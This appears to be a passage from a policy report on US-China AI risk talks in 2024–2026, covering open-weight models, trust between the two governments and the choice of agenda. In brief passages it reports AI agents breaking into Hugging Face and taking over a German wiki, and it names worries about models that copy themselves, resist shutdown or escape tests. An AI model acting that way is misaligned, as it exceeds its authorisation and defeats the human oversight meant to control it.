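Open models have other advantages for defenders. A hospital can run one on its own machines without sending patient records to an outside company, and can adapt it to its own network. Nobody can withdraw it during an emergency. Hugging Face sells services built around open models, so Delangue has a commercial interest in this argument, but the companies asking for tighter rules have one too. Roytburg notes that a few well-funded companies can most easily afford extensive testing and verification.

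One answer to Delangue is that closed developers should let trusted defenders past the filters. OpenAI and Anthropic already require organizations to register before using their models with the strongest hacking skills, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. Trusted access would probably have helped Hugging Face, which is well known in the industry. It would be less help to a small, unregistered company that discovers a break-in on a Friday night, and a company in China might never get approval.

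Analyzing the July break-in also took less skill from the model than the debate suggests. GLM-5.2 managed it despite earning only about a fifth of the points on CAISI's test of building attacks. The incident is good evidence that defenders need capable models they control, but much weaker evidence that laboratories should publish every new attack skill as soon as they develop it.

### Measures short of a ban

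Washington and Beijing could reduce the danger without banning open release. Qi Haotian, a Chinese participant in the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue, argues that cooperation must leave room for economic development, so it should target particular kinds of misuse rather than the spread of AI in general. The measures below differ in who would pay for them and how much they depend on other countries.

| Measure | Who bears most of the cost | Whether two countries are enough |
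|---|---|---|
| Testing before publication | Developers of open models, who are mostly Chinese | Largely, while nearly all the strongest models come from these two countries |
| Delayed release of dangerous abilities | Chinese developers, who lose users and outside computing power | Only until a developer elsewhere publishes an equally capable model |
| Sharing information on attackers | Developers of closed models, who are mostly American, and intelligence agencies | Yes, though more countries would supply more cases |
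| Police cooperation | Police, and governments that tolerate useful criminals | Only if the suspects, servers or money are in one of the two |
| Faster repair of software | Software makers and everyone who installs the updates | Yes, and either country could start alone |

#### Testing before publication

A test of an open model should assume that somebody will remove its safeguards. The House committee estimates that removing them from Z.ai's newest model takes a few thousand dollars' worth of computing. A laboratory could spend that money itself before publishing a model, and decide whether to publish based on how the model behaves without its safeguards.

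Each government could test its own country's models by a common method, so neither would have to hand an unreleased model to its rival. Kyle Chan of Brookings proposes shared guidelines on which cyber, chemical and biological requests models should refuse. MacCarthy and Schonander suggest that the two countries also collaborate on safeguards that still work after a user modifies the model, which is an unsolved technical problem.

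Testing helps only if a bad result changes what the developer does. A developer can tighten a closed model's filters after launch, but it has to decide how to respond to an open model's test results before publishing it.

#### Delayed release

Chinese companies already separate the launch of a model from the release of its weights. Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on 16 July and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. It launched K3.1 Pro in October and published the weights in November. Z.ai used its two-week delay for GLM-5.3 to test the model with vetted security partners, then published it under a license that lets almost anyone use and change it.

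Two weeks may be enough to find a serious problem in a model, but it is much too short for every hospital to update its computers. A three-month delay would help more. During that time, the developer could still sell access through its own service and watch for misuse. But it couldn't rely on hosting companies to run the model, which would hurt developers with few chips of their own the most.

A company is unlikely to wait three months if its competitors don't, so all of them would have to be required to wait. China's draft licensing system could impose that requirement. American officials would have little to offer in return, since leading American companies rarely publish open models. MacCarthy and Schonander advise against trading chips for limits on such models.

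#### Information on attackers

Chan suggests that the governments share what attackers asked models to do, examples of their prompts, patterns in their behavior and, where possible, the attackers' identities. Most of this information would come from American developers of closed models, who can see what their customers ask. Chinese companies that host models for others could also contribute some records.

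American companies would have good reason to hesitate, because sharing examples of attackers they caught would also reveal how they caught them. Anthropic attributed one of its best-known cases to the Chinese state and would be unlikely to want to share that file with Beijing. The exchange would have to start with cases in which neither government is a suspect, such as fraud gangs that steal from people in both countries.

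#### Police cooperation

Arresting criminals works no matter which AI model they used. Chan notes that the United States and China have cooperated before, to a limited degree, on terrorism, cybercrime and drugs. They could start by preserving server records for each other, since these may disappear within weeks.

But many ransomware gangs work from Russia or other countries outside both governments' reach, so Zheng Lefeng, another Chinese participant in the dialogue, argues that a bilateral agreement is only a start. Controls on nuclear material kept weapons from terrorists because the material was scarce and governments could guard it. AI models are easy to copy and already spread across ordinary businesses, so Zheng wants Washington and Beijing to take any agreement they reach to the United Nations and persuade other countries to join.

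#### Faster repair

American and Chinese organizations run much of the same software. A Linux fix protects any bank that installs it, whether in Shanghai or Chicago, even if an American team found the flaw with a model that no Chinese company may use. Software written and used mainly in China benefits less from the American program, but Chinese companies can now search it for flaws with Kimi K3.1 Pro.

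Finding software flaws is often easier than fixing them, so governments could pay the volunteers who maintain widely used free software and send technicians to hospitals and water companies that cannot afford their own. Washington and Beijing would not need to trust each other or decide whose models people may download.

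## What earlier talks achieved and why they stalled

Testing models by a common method, or sharing files on attackers, would take regular meetings between people who understand the technology. The United States and China tried to start such meetings once before, in May 2024, when officials met for one day in Geneva. They disagreed about what they had come to discuss and held no second round for more than two years. Unofficial groups kept talking in the meantime, and by May 2026 they had covered all three subjects the Journal reported.

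### From Woodside to Geneva

Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met at Woodside, California, in November 2023 and agreed that government experts should discuss the risks of advanced AI. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, later said that Xi and his foreign minister, Wang Yi, seemed convinced in private that AI required some cooperation. But he thought they felt much less urgency than the Americans and expected a long process, according to *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk*, a May 2026 newspaper report.

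Arranging a single meeting took six months. In late January 2024, after meeting Wang in Thailand, Sullivan said the talks would take place in the spring. Magnier reported in *Nuclear weapons and poison pills* that their scope was still undecided. In April, Secretary of State Antony Blinken and Wang agreed in Beijing to go ahead with the talks.

Just before the Geneva meeting, the two governments described it differently. An American official told reporters that the talks would focus on risk and safety, especially of advanced systems, and would not aim for any major deal, according to Radio Free Asia's *US, Chinese officials head to Geneva for AI talks*. Martina and Hunnicutt's *US, China meet in Geneva to discuss AI risks* reported that officials also stressed that US policies were not up for negotiation. China's foreign ministry announced a wider agenda of technological risks, global governance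 and "other issues of respective concern", according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. to hold first meeting of inter-governmental dialogue on AI* (2024). The last item was broad enough to include the American export controls on chips.

The table draws on the White House's *Statement from NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks on AI* (2024) and on the Chinese foreign ministry's summary, which the newsletter Geopolitechs translated.

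| | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Leaders | Tarun Chhabra of the National Security Council and Seth Center, the State Department's acting envoy for emerging technology | Yang Tao, head of the foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania |
| Other bodies present | Commerce Department | Science ministry, industry ministry, economic planning commission, internet regulator (CAC) and the Communist Party's foreign affairs office |
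| Points each government says it raised | AI should be safe, secure and trustworthy; concern over misuse of AI, including by China | The UN should lead AI governance; objection to American "restrictions and pressure" |

Four attendees gave the newspaper a less polite account, saying that the Chinese delegates dismissed American concerns about runaway AI as academic and quickly turned the conversation to export controls.

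The governments published separate summaries the next day. The Americans called the discussion "candid and constructive", and diplomats usually use "candid" to mean that the two sides disagreed. The Americans also affirmed the need to keep lines of communication open, and the Chinese ministry said both sides would carry out what the presidents had agreed at Woodside. Neither government announced a date for another meeting.

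In *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority*, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) are probably wrong to describe the Geneva talks as focused on military uses of AI. Neither summary mentions weapons, and neither government listed its defense ministry among the participants. Of the Journal's three subjects, only the behavior of AI models clearly came up. The Americans raised misuse, but named only the Chinese state as a culprit.

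### Why Geneva produced so little

Rush Doshi, who negotiated for the Biden administration, argues that China limited what the talks could accomplish by sending its foreign ministry instead of a technical agency, according to The Decoder. Yang Tao's department does handle regional relations rather than technology. But CAC and the science and industry ministries also attended, so Doshi's criticism applies better to who led the delegation than to who was in it. Singer similarly says that the Americans brought technical experts to discuss extreme risks in detail, but met foreign policy experts who wanted the export controls lifted.

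The delegates may also have found the American worries far-fetched. Sullivan says Chinese leaders cared less than Americans about artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do any intellectual task a person can. The Chinese leaders wanted to spread AI through factories and services, so loss of control seemed abstract to them. Daniel Remler, who led AI policy at the State Department and was in Geneva, doubts this explanation. He says Chinese technologists follow American AI closely and that China is behind because it lacks computing power, not because it chose another path. If he is right, some delegates may have understood the danger and preferred not to discuss it with Americans.

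Nearly everything known about the mood in the room comes from the American side. In its published explanation, the Chinese government said that Washington was restricting Chinese AI and that Beijing took a "stern stance" against the restrictions. From Beijing's point of view, the Americans wanted help with a hypothetical danger while their chip controls were doing actual harm. Sullivan acknowledges that Chinese officials naturally suspect a trap in any American initiative to limit a capability.

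Some Americans suspect a trap too. The newspaper report describes a pattern in which Beijing pleads that it is behind and wins concessions that Washington later regrets. One example it gives is China's entry into the World Trade Organization.

The harshest verdict comes from Ryan Hass, a former US official now at Brookings. In Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026), he calls the 2024 meeting "shambolic" and "diplomatically unprepared" because the two sides arrived with different expectations of the agenda and the outcome. His explanation fits the evidence best, since anyone who compared the two announcements beforehand could have seen the mismatch. Better preparation would not have settled the dispute over chips, though. At most, diplomats could have given it a separate session and kept the rest of the day for the experts.

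The Geneva talks had no second round. Sullivan says he urged the incoming Trump team to continue the dialogue, but that the new administration took a far more laissez-faire view of AI and did not seem very interested. Fudan University researchers also say that a planned second round did not go ahead after Trump returned to office. Biden remained president for eight months after Geneva, though, so the change of government explains why the pause lasted so long but not why it began. During those months, Biden and Xi still agreed on their one sentence about nuclear weapons. In October 2025, Trump and Xi met in Busan, South Korea, and named AI as a promising area for cooperation, but no talks between officials followed until 2026.

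### What the unofficial talks covered

Unofficial meetings can help governments plan talks they are not ready to negotiate openly. After Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan in 2022, China cut off talks between the two militaries. Sarah Beran, then the top China official on the National Security Council, says American officials used unofficial meetings to suggest who might attend renewed talks and what they might discuss. They then negotiated the details formally, and Biden and Xi agreed at Woodside to resume the talks, according to NPR's *When Trump and Xi meet they will discuss AI* (2026).

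#### Brookings and Tsinghua

The first three rounds of the dialogue between Brookings and Tsinghua University dealt with military systems that use AI. They took place in Beijing in October 2019, in Munich in February 2020 and online in October 2020. Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice foreign minister, and John Allen, a retired American general, helped lead them. In *Together, The U.S. And China Can Reduce The Risks From AI* (2020), Fu and Allen called on both countries to develop common norms. The Berggruen Institute and the Minderoo Foundation paid for the meetings, according to Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue*.

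The subject later widened. At the 12th round, in Munich on 13 and 14 February 2025, the two teams proposed 20 terms related to AI risk, and each wrote its own definitions for nine of them, according to Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part I)* (2025). Nine pairs of definitions is a modest result after more than five years of meetings. The two teams have also published essays on military crises and, by early May 2026, on non-state actors.

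Supporters credit the unofficial talks with contributing to an official statement as well as glossaries. Jack Shanahan, the retired Air Force general, told NPR that the 2024 statement on nuclear weapons was possible only because of years of quiet unofficial dialogue on that topic. The timing supports his claim, since Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group told Magnier early that year that participants in such talks were trying to define an autonomous weapon and to work out what human control over weapons of mass destruction would mean. But Shanahan took part in these dialogues himself, and the statement required so little of both governments that they might have agreed to it anyway.

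MacCarthy and Schonander also credit the Brookings–Tsinghua meetings with helping to prepare the Geneva talks. If so, the preparation did not produce an agreed agenda. Hass, who has taken part in those meetings for seven years, called the Geneva talks unprepared.

#### The National Committee on US-China Relations

The National Committee on U.S.-China Relations, which hosted Bessent's speech in November 2026, runs a dialogue on the digital economy with the China-U.S. Green Fund. The eighth round met in Beijing from 28 to 31 October 2025 and ended with a joint text, the *U.S.-China Track II Dialogue on the Digital Economy Consensus Agreement* (2025).

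The participants recommended a high-level dialogue between leading laboratories and safety experts on loss of control over AI, protected from changes in the wider relationship. They cited AI agents as a reason for urgency, nine months before agents broke into Hugging Face. They also wanted the governments to promise not to launch cyberattacks on each other's AI data centers or critical infrastructure. They thought making the two countries' testing methods compatible was more realistic than agreeing on uniform standards.

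Their text does not mention autonomous weapons or non-state attackers. They discussed open-weight models as a matter of competition and regulation, not as tools for criminals.

They also identified a translation problem that may have made Geneva harder. The Chinese word 安全 (*anquan*) can mean both safety and security. An American who proposes talks on "AI safety" may be thinking of a model that escapes its test environment, while a Chinese official may think of threats to the state. NPR describes a similar difference in priorities, with Washington concerned about cyberattacks and loss of control, and Beijing about keeping its political system stable and making its own hardware.

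#### Craig Mundie's exchanges

Much less is known about the private exchanges between Craig Mundie and his Chinese counterparts. The participants told the Journal what they discussed, but the accounts of its article contain no dates or references to documents. One subject was frontier model safety, which would naturally include models that behave unexpectedly. Another was strategic stability, which might include autonomous weapons but could just as well mean nuclear forces.

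| Exchange | Models that behave unexpectedly | Autonomous military systems | Non-state attackers | Dates and documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geneva (official) | Yes, as runaway AI | No sign of it | No sign of it | May 2024; two separate summaries |
| Brookings–Tsinghua | Partly, through risk terms and essays on military malfunctions | Yes, from the start | Yes | Since October 2019; article in 2020, glossary in 2025, essays by both teams |
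| National Committee | Yes, as loss of control | No | No | October 2025; joint text |
| Craig Mundie's | Probably | Unclear | Not reported | None public |

These exchanges work partly because they are unofficial. Samm Sacks of Johns Hopkins University, who joined several unofficial AI discussions in Shanghai and Beijing in the summer of 2026, says people speak more candidly when they do not have to reach a public consensus. Scott Kennedy, who takes part in another dialogue, told NPR that such talks can buy time and prepare the ground, but "don't fill that vacuum" when governments fail to lead.

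### Finance and trade officials take over

The people in charge had changed completely by 2026. The National Security Council, the State Department and the Chinese foreign ministry had run the Geneva talks. In New York, Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng led teams of finance and trade officials, who were already meeting often. Bessent had taken an interest in AI after leaders of the largest American banks told him how vulnerable their banks were to Mythos, and he advised colleagues that the government should review future models before release.

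China's lead official is also far more senior than Yang Tao, who led in 2024. Yang ran one department of the foreign ministry and could do little more than state positions. A vice premier can take a proposal to the top leadership and order several economic ministries to work on it. MacCarthy and Schonander report that for a while there were rumors Beijing might send someone even more senior, Cai Qi of the Politburo Standing Committee, the Communist Party's top decision-making body. The consultant Paul Triolo replied that senior officials would help only if both sides also brought experts in AI, cyberattacks and intelligence.

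Finance and trade officials can set dates, keep the meetings going between summits and agree that an incident channel should exist, all on their own. They are also well placed to deal with an attack on banks, because they know whom to call when payments stop. The Treasury can sanction a ransomware gang and the companies that move its money. Of the Journal's three subjects, they are therefore best suited to handle attacks by non-state actors, at least when the target is financial.

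Bessent and He can agree to compare methods for testing how models behave, but they need other people to judge the results. Singer recommends that the US government work closely with the companies that build frontier models, which know the models best, while allowing for the companies' own interests.

Bessent and He Lifeng have even less authority over military questions. The Treasury cannot tell the US Navy how far to keep its uncrewed boats from Chinese ones. He Lifeng cannot give orders to the Chinese navy either, because the armed forces answer to the Central Military Commission, which Xi chairs. Bessent could announce in November that the presidents wanted people involved in military decisions, but only the Pentagon and its Chinese counterpart could turn that into rules for armed boats.

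The trade setting also revives the dispute that spoiled the Geneva talks. Before the May summit, the Fudan researchers expected the new talks to lean toward trade and to advance "around export controls and model governance". Greer has since excluded export controls, but trade negotiators are used to trading concessions. Singer wants Washington to reject any deal of "chips for safety", and MacCarthy and Schonander want the AI talks to be an exchange of information with no bargaining. That is harder when the same officials are also negotiating tariffs. A collapse of the tariff truce could also end the AI talks, much as Pelosi's visit ended the military ones.

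The prospects are also better than in 2024 in that Chinese experts now take extreme risks more seriously. Singer points to tests by the Shanghai AI Laboratory. Anthropic cofounder Jack Clark called their results similar to his own company's. Shanahan says his Chinese counterparts in the unofficial meetings still see their country as the underdog but now think AI is too important not to discuss.

That makes leaving the experts out more damaging. MacCarthy and Schonander recommend sending senior officials and technical specialists together, and the National Committee's participants asked for the same thing in 2025. Bessent and He could do this without giving up control of the talks, by setting up one working group of model testers and another of military officers.

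## Why these subjects and not broader ones

No official has publicly explained why the talks would cover unexpected model behavior, autonomous military systems and attacks by non-state actors, and neither government has confirmed that list. Any explanation is therefore an inference from what the two sides want, what they refuse and what they have done since May. The evidence best supports the explanation that these risks could harm both countries and that officials can discuss them without slowing their own companies.

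### Seven subjects the list leaves out

The table lists seven broader subjects that a dialogue on AI could easily have included, and shows which government would want to discuss each. The entries for disinformation, surveillance and jobs are the least certain, because officials have hardly mentioned those subjects in connection with the talks.

| Subject | Who would want to discuss it | Who would refuse |
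|---|---|---|
| Slowing or capping frontier development | Neither government | Both |
| Binding global rules | China, at least in principle | United States |
| Chip export controls | China | United States |
| Copying of American models | United States | China |
| Disinformation and social stability | Each, about the threats it fears | Each, about its own conduct |
| Surveillance | Possibly the United States | China |
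| Jobs | Neither has shown much interest | Neither has a strong reason to |

Bessent said in June that America's "biggest risk" on AI was China getting ahead (Seth, 2026, *America's 'biggest risk' on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*). Trump holds the same view. He told reporters in September, "Whoever wins with AI wins" (ABC News, 2026, *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?*). That month, Dario Amodei of Anthropic announced a precautionary slowdown of AI development, and Sam Altman of OpenAI scaled back his company's work. Trump and Xi met a few weeks later but did not announce a similar slowdown.

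Beijing is keener on global rules, provided the United Nations has the central role. In Shenzhen, Trump opposed such rules while Xi urged the two countries to coordinate on safety, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Xi risks little by taking this position as long as Washington refuses.

The presidents have discussed chip controls, but the AI talks don't cover them. During the May summit, Greer said that chips were "not a major topic of discussion". Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026) recounts that Trump first said the issue "didn't come up", then that it "did come up" and that "something could happen on that". Around the same time, the Commerce Department reportedly allowed about ten Chinese companies to buy up to 75,000 Nvidia H200 chips each. Lawder and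 Chiacu report that the department tightened other chip restrictions in November, three days before Trump met Xi in Shenzhen. American officials do change chip policy, but they won't negotiate it in talks about safety.

China objects to Washington deciding which chips it may buy, and approving a shipment of second-best chips does not resolve that objection. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute writes in DigiChina that Chinese officials had slowed earlier H200 purchases because they feared depending on American technology. In November Bessent was still complaining of a "paucity of orders".

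Asia Times (2026) expected intellectual property protection to be near the top of the September summit's agenda, but the AI passages in the fact sheets that followed do not mention it. An American official who raised the copying of American models would be accusing named Chinese companies of theft, and the Chinese side would have nothing to gain from the discussion.

The two governments have different concerns about disinformation. Chinese regulators worry about content that could stir up the public against the state, while Americans worry more about foreign influence and about models that are unusually good at persuading people. US negotiators would be discussing censorship if they accepted the Chinese view of the problem, and Chinese negotiators might have to discuss their own government's influence campaigns if they accepted the American one.

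Surveillance would lead to a similar quarrel. The Americans could raise China's monitoring of its citizens, which Beijing would probably call an internal affair. Chinese officials could reply that the Pentagon had just punished Anthropic, whose terms ruled out mass surveillance of Americans.

AI's effect on jobs would be a less contentious subject. Asia Times writes that the governments would discuss how to regulate models that could, among other things, "upend labor markets". That phrase describes what the models might do and isn't clear evidence that jobs are on the agenda. A government can retrain workers who lose their jobs to AI, or support their incomes, without asking its rival.

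### Five explanations for the choice

#### Both countries would lose from these harms

In New York in September, Bessent spoke of "common threats", as would be expected if officials had picked the subjects because the harms were shared. The Fudan University researchers had noticed the same approach in May. They thought Bessent's focus on non-state actors moved the dialogue away from military competition between the two countries and toward a threat both could accept as real.

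Both countries could also lose jobs to AI, so shared harm cannot be the whole explanation. Unlike with job losses, one government can do much less about a danger that comes from abroad. A Chinese bank can fix its own software, but Beijing can't supervise an American laboratory's test agents. Singer describes a suitable agenda as the misuse cases "that neither government can contain alone". By that standard, the Journal's list should have included biological weapons, because an engineered disease would spread across borders. The list omitted them, but Bessent added them in September.

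Shared harm explains the choice of autonomous weapons less well. Both countries would lose from an accidental war, but each expects to gain from having better weapons than the other. If shared harm guided the choice, we would expect officials to discuss keeping people involved but not how many weapons each side builds. That is roughly what happened in November. Bessent said the understanding on human involvement had "nothing to do with competition", and he mentioned no limit on the weapons themselves.

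Agreement can be slow even when the two countries share an interest. Jake Sullivan writes in Asialink that the 2024 sentence on nuclear weapons took more than a year to negotiate. Russia had opposed similar language in multilateral bodies, so China had to take a different position from a close partner to accept it.

#### None of these subjects requires slowing down

If this explanation is right, the governments will accept warnings, meetings and shared test methods, and reject anything that limits what their companies build. Events since September fit this closely. At the White House summit, Trump agreed to the incident channel but also said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to The Straits Times. Kelly and colleagues note that the summit ended without a formal AI agreement. In Shenzhen, Trump opposed global rules, and the next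 day Bessent announced the understanding on military decisions, which places no requirements on AI companies.

Any of the three subjects could still lead to a demand to slow down. Requiring every model to pass six months of tests would delay releases in both countries, and a limit on publishing weights would hold back Chinese companies. The governments may have picked these subjects because there is much to discuss before either side has to make such a demand.

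The explanation accounts well for the absence of a cap on development but poorly for some other omissions. Relaxing chip controls would speed China up, and surveillance has little to do with the pace of development. Those two subjects are probably missing because one government would refuse to discuss them.

#### Recent events made these risks urgent

The Journal's article appeared a month after Anthropic announced Mythos. Lee says the announcement shifted the discussion from "abstract, feel-good governance language" to weaknesses in computer networks. According to her, Chinese officials first suspected the announcement was American hype or a pretext for denying China access, and only later became concerned about the model's abilities.

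People preparing for talks before April named similar subjects, which suggests that Mythos did not determine the choice. Sullivan's essay, which Asialink published in January, discusses terrorists with AI tools, military systems that trigger a conflict by accident, and powerful models that pursue aims their makers never intended. He also warned that AI trading programs could crash a market, which the Journal's list does not mention. Participants in the unofficial dialogues had worked on similar subjects for years.

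Events explain the timing and emphasis better. In May, when banks were worrying about Mythos, Bessent talked about keeping models away from non-state actors. In late September, two months after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, he also mentioned agents that nobody can control.

The incidents may also have changed who wanted to discuss runaway AI. In Geneva, American officials had tried to interest a doubtful Chinese delegation in the subject. By autumn 2026, Chinese officials had good reason to raise it themselves. Imran Khalid points out in *U.S.-China AI Security Talks Need Shared Rules Not Grievances* (2026) that no Chinese model, laboratory or engineer was involved in the Hugging Face break-in. The same was true when OpenAI agents took over a German wiki and posted on it about 18,000 times.

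#### Abstract subjects had failed before

After the Geneva meeting, officials had reason to prefer problems they could illustrate with a real case. But they did not simply drop what had failed there, since "models that behave unexpectedly" is close to a plainer name for runaway AI, which the Chinese delegates reportedly dismissed as academic. Both governments have since moved back toward the language of control, and the phrase in the September fact sheets, "risks and benefits", is also very abstract.

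A better version of this explanation is that the subject became less abstract. Singer argues that recognition of extreme risks is "no longer one-sided", because Chinese researchers now test for them too. In 2024 an American had to ask the Chinese delegation to imagine an agent escaping from a test, but since July 2026 either side has been able to cite a report of a real incident.

#### The sources disclosed only part of the agenda

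Other accounts of the talks are consistent with the Journal's sources having left things out. Bessent later mentioned biological weapons and pre-release testing. In July, Reuters reported, citing five unnamed people, that the two governments were worried about the risks of "each other's" frontier models, according to AsiaOne's *US, China to hold AI talks in September, sources say* (2026). The danger in that account comes from the rival country, whereas the Journal's account attributes it partly to criminals and terrorists.

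Both governments are also selective about what they publicize. Liu (2026), in *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing*, compares their accounts of the May summit and finds that Washington emphasized deals and Beijing a doctrine. She calls this a "mutually useful ambiguity". The people who leaked an AI agenda a week before the summit probably had similar motives.

This explanation is hard to test because almost any later subject would seem to confirm it. It also does not explain why the sources named these three risks. People who wanted the talks to happen would naturally mention dangers that sounded urgent and did not seem to threaten either country's lead. So even an incomplete list is useful evidence of what officials thought they could defend in public.

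### What American and Chinese documents agree on

If the two governments chose harms that both already feared, their domestic policies should reflect similar worries. *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025), a study from before the talks, allows a rough check. It compared 44 documents collected in April 2024, 30 Chinese and 14 American, including laws, technical standards, company white papers and the reports that companies publish with new models.

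Bilingual researchers read the documents line by line, marked 430 passages, and sorted them by risk or type of regulation. They left out international declarations to focus on what each country tells its own people and companies. Two researchers then separately rated the overlap on each topic and discussed any disagreement until they settled it. "Strong" meant that most or all of the material agreed, "moderate" meant partial agreement with important differences, and "weak" meant that most of the evidence pointed to different understandings or priorities.

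The table matches the study's categories to the Journal's subjects. The matching is approximate, because the researchers were not testing that list.

| Reported subject | Closest category in the study | Overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Models that behave unexpectedly | Poor reliability: a system fails under normal conditions | Strong |
| | Lack of robustness: a system fails under unusual conditions | Moderate |
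| | Models that copy themselves or evade human control | Rated only as part of dangerous capabilities |
| Autonomous military systems | None | Not measured |
| Attacks by non-state actors | Dangerous capabilities, including help with cyberattacks and weapons | Moderate |
| | Weak cybersecurity, including theft of model weights | Moderate |

The countries agreed most about wanting AI products to work without failing. The study found some Chinese concern about models escaping human control, but far more discussion of it in American documents. Officials have since emphasized loss of control, even though the documents agreed less about it. This suggests that Chinese thinking has changed or that the documents were a poor guide to it.

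The two countries described misuse in similar words but worried about partly different things. In 2024, one Chinese standard mentioned that AI could help make chemical or biological weapons, but a later draft removed the reference. A Chinese test covered dangerous chemicals as forbidden content, alongside gambling and pornography. American documents focused on how much a model would help someone build a weapon, beyond what that person could already find online. A model could pass the Chinese test by refusing to discuss poisons and still help a skilled attacker who worded the request differently.

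The study recommends that the governments discuss how to keep advanced AI from non-state actors, which matches the Journal's third subject. One reason it gives is that both countries want to stop the theft of model weights. But they could agree about theft and still disagree about open models, which anyone can get without stealing because their developers publish them.

Some of the omitted subjects also fit the findings. Privacy was the only risk with weak overlap, so it's unsurprising that nobody reported surveillance as a topic. American AI companies worried about models' ability to persuade people. Chinese documents showed little concern about that ability, although China's older rules cover algorithms that might mobilize the public.

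However, agreement alone did not put a subject on the list. The countries agreed strongly that users should know how AI systems work, and partly agreed about bias, but no account of the talks mentions either subject. Each government can deal with those problems through its own consumer rules. The study recommends leaving reliability to standards bodies and the labeling of AI content to industry groups, and reserving government talks for national security. That supports the idea that the governments chose dangers they could not deal with alone.

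The comparison has serious limits. It had no category for autonomous weapons, so it can't explain why they were on the list. The executive branch supplied 161 of the 189 American passages, many of them from an order by President Biden that Trump has since rescinded. The study is therefore a better guide to what Biden's officials could have discussed with China than to what Bessent can. Siddiqui and colleagues also warn that common ground does not show where talks would be most valuable.

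### Whether the list is really narrow

"Models that behave unexpectedly" can include loss of control, the broadest safety worry, though the phrase sounds limited and technical. ABC News reports that in September a senior safety researcher at Anthropic put the chance that AI could "kill all humans" in the next decade at 10 percent. That risk would fall under this subject, so the subject is at least as broad as any of those omitted.

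The reported wording could describe two very different meetings. In one, engineers would compare cases in which a model invented a fact, wrote faulty code or gave bad advice to the operator of a power grid. MacCarthy and Schonander mean roughly this when they include reliability in their short list of subjects. In the other, officials would discuss what to do about a system that copies itself to other computers and resists being switched off. The consultant Paul Triolo says Mythos has increased concern in Washington and Beijing about loss of control, along with cyber and biological risks.

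The three subjects are therefore narrow mainly in what they have required of governments so far. Officials can discuss human extinction and still agree only to exchange phone numbers. This makes the choice of subjects easier to understand, because the governments only had to avoid the most demanding remedies, not the largest dangers.

The scope could also grow. Bessent said in November that as the technology advances, "so will the need to engage in new areas of risk management". He did not name those areas.

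### Distrust in Washington

American objections to the talks do not follow party lines. After the May summit, Semafor asked three senators about the plan. Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, was not sure that China was "a trustworthy partner" and thought the talks would probably involve theft of intellectual property. Andy Kim, another Democrat and a former State Department officer, was open to them but wanted more details. James Lankford, a Republican, supported them.

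Blumenthal makes two points, and the one about trust is easier to answer. If Washington stopped a useful project because China had promised to stop one too, a broken promise would put the United States at a disadvantage. But MacCarthy and Schonander want each country to adopt only the safety measures it considers worthwhile regardless of what the other does. An American company that learns a better way to isolate its tests still benefits if its Chinese competitors ignore the advice.

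Theft is a better reason for caution, because exchanging methods means giving something away. Singer would set limits in advance. American experts could explain how they organize a team that tries to make a model misbehave. They should not share the specialist biological knowledge that developers feed into models, or explain how they prompt models to reveal sensitive data. AI companies could help negotiators avoid revealing trade secrets by accident. Even with these limits, a Chinese expert could learn something from the questions that American experts ask and the ones they refuse to answer.

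The Heritage Foundation, a conservative research institute in Washington, raises a related worry in *Xi Comes to Washington* (2026), which warns against trading lasting strategic advantages for temporary diplomatic gains. That is a strong argument against easing chip controls in return for Chinese promises about safety, a bargain Singer also rejects. It is a much weaker argument against an incident channel, which would give China no chips.

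Some former officials reply that the United States would learn from China too. Jeannette Chu, who handled export controls at the American embassy in Beijing from 2005 to 2010, calls dialogue "self-preservation" in Chow (2026), *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*. She says talking lets Americans see where Chinese AI is going and what has succeeded or failed. She adds that a country that shuts itself out cannot understand the other's vulnerabilities, "much less how to exploit it".

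Her argument may persuade a skeptical senator, but it would alarm a Chinese delegate, who would hear that the Americans had come to look for weaknesses. Both delegations will probably try to learn more than they reveal. The subjects that stay on the agenda will be those where each side gains something even from a guarded conversation, such as how to recognize a runaway agent in a network's records.

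Sullivan argues that the rivalry makes diplomacy essential, and that it would be "deeply irresponsible" for the two countries to race ahead without talking to each other about the risks. He does not want the competition to stop, and as Biden's national security adviser he worked to keep the American lead in AI. Chris McGuire, another former Biden official, wants tighter chip controls but thinks they would not "preclude co-operation with China on AI safety", as MacCarthy and Schonander report.

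### Distrust in Beijing

Chinese critics suspect that a stronger United States wants to write the rules. Chen Xia, a columnist quoted by Asia Times, argued before the September summit that Washington was using the talks to push global regulations that would keep other countries at a permanent disadvantage. He expected "a handful of toothless risk management clauses" and no compromise on chips. He also thought the American interest in talks was a tactic for the midterm elections, and that the policy of containing China would become more obvious afterward.

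Some of this has held up well. The September summit produced a dialogue and a channel with no means of enforcement. After the elections, the Commerce Department tightened its chip restrictions, and disputes over chips remained after the Shenzhen meeting, according to *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026). But Washington kept talking to Beijing after the vote, which a purely electoral tactic would not explain. Trump has also opposed global rules, which Chen accused him of seeking.

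Bessent's remarks in May about America's lead and spreading American values give Chen's suspicion a firmer basis. The Fudan researchers took them as a sign that Washington wanted a leading role in setting global norms.

They also questioned how large the lead was, citing a Stanford University report that the best American model was only 2.7 percent ahead of the best Chinese one on the Arena benchmark in March 2026. Models can be close on a general benchmark but further apart in hacking skill, where American government testers found Chinese models several months behind. Still, China has enough AI expertise of its own to question American test methods.

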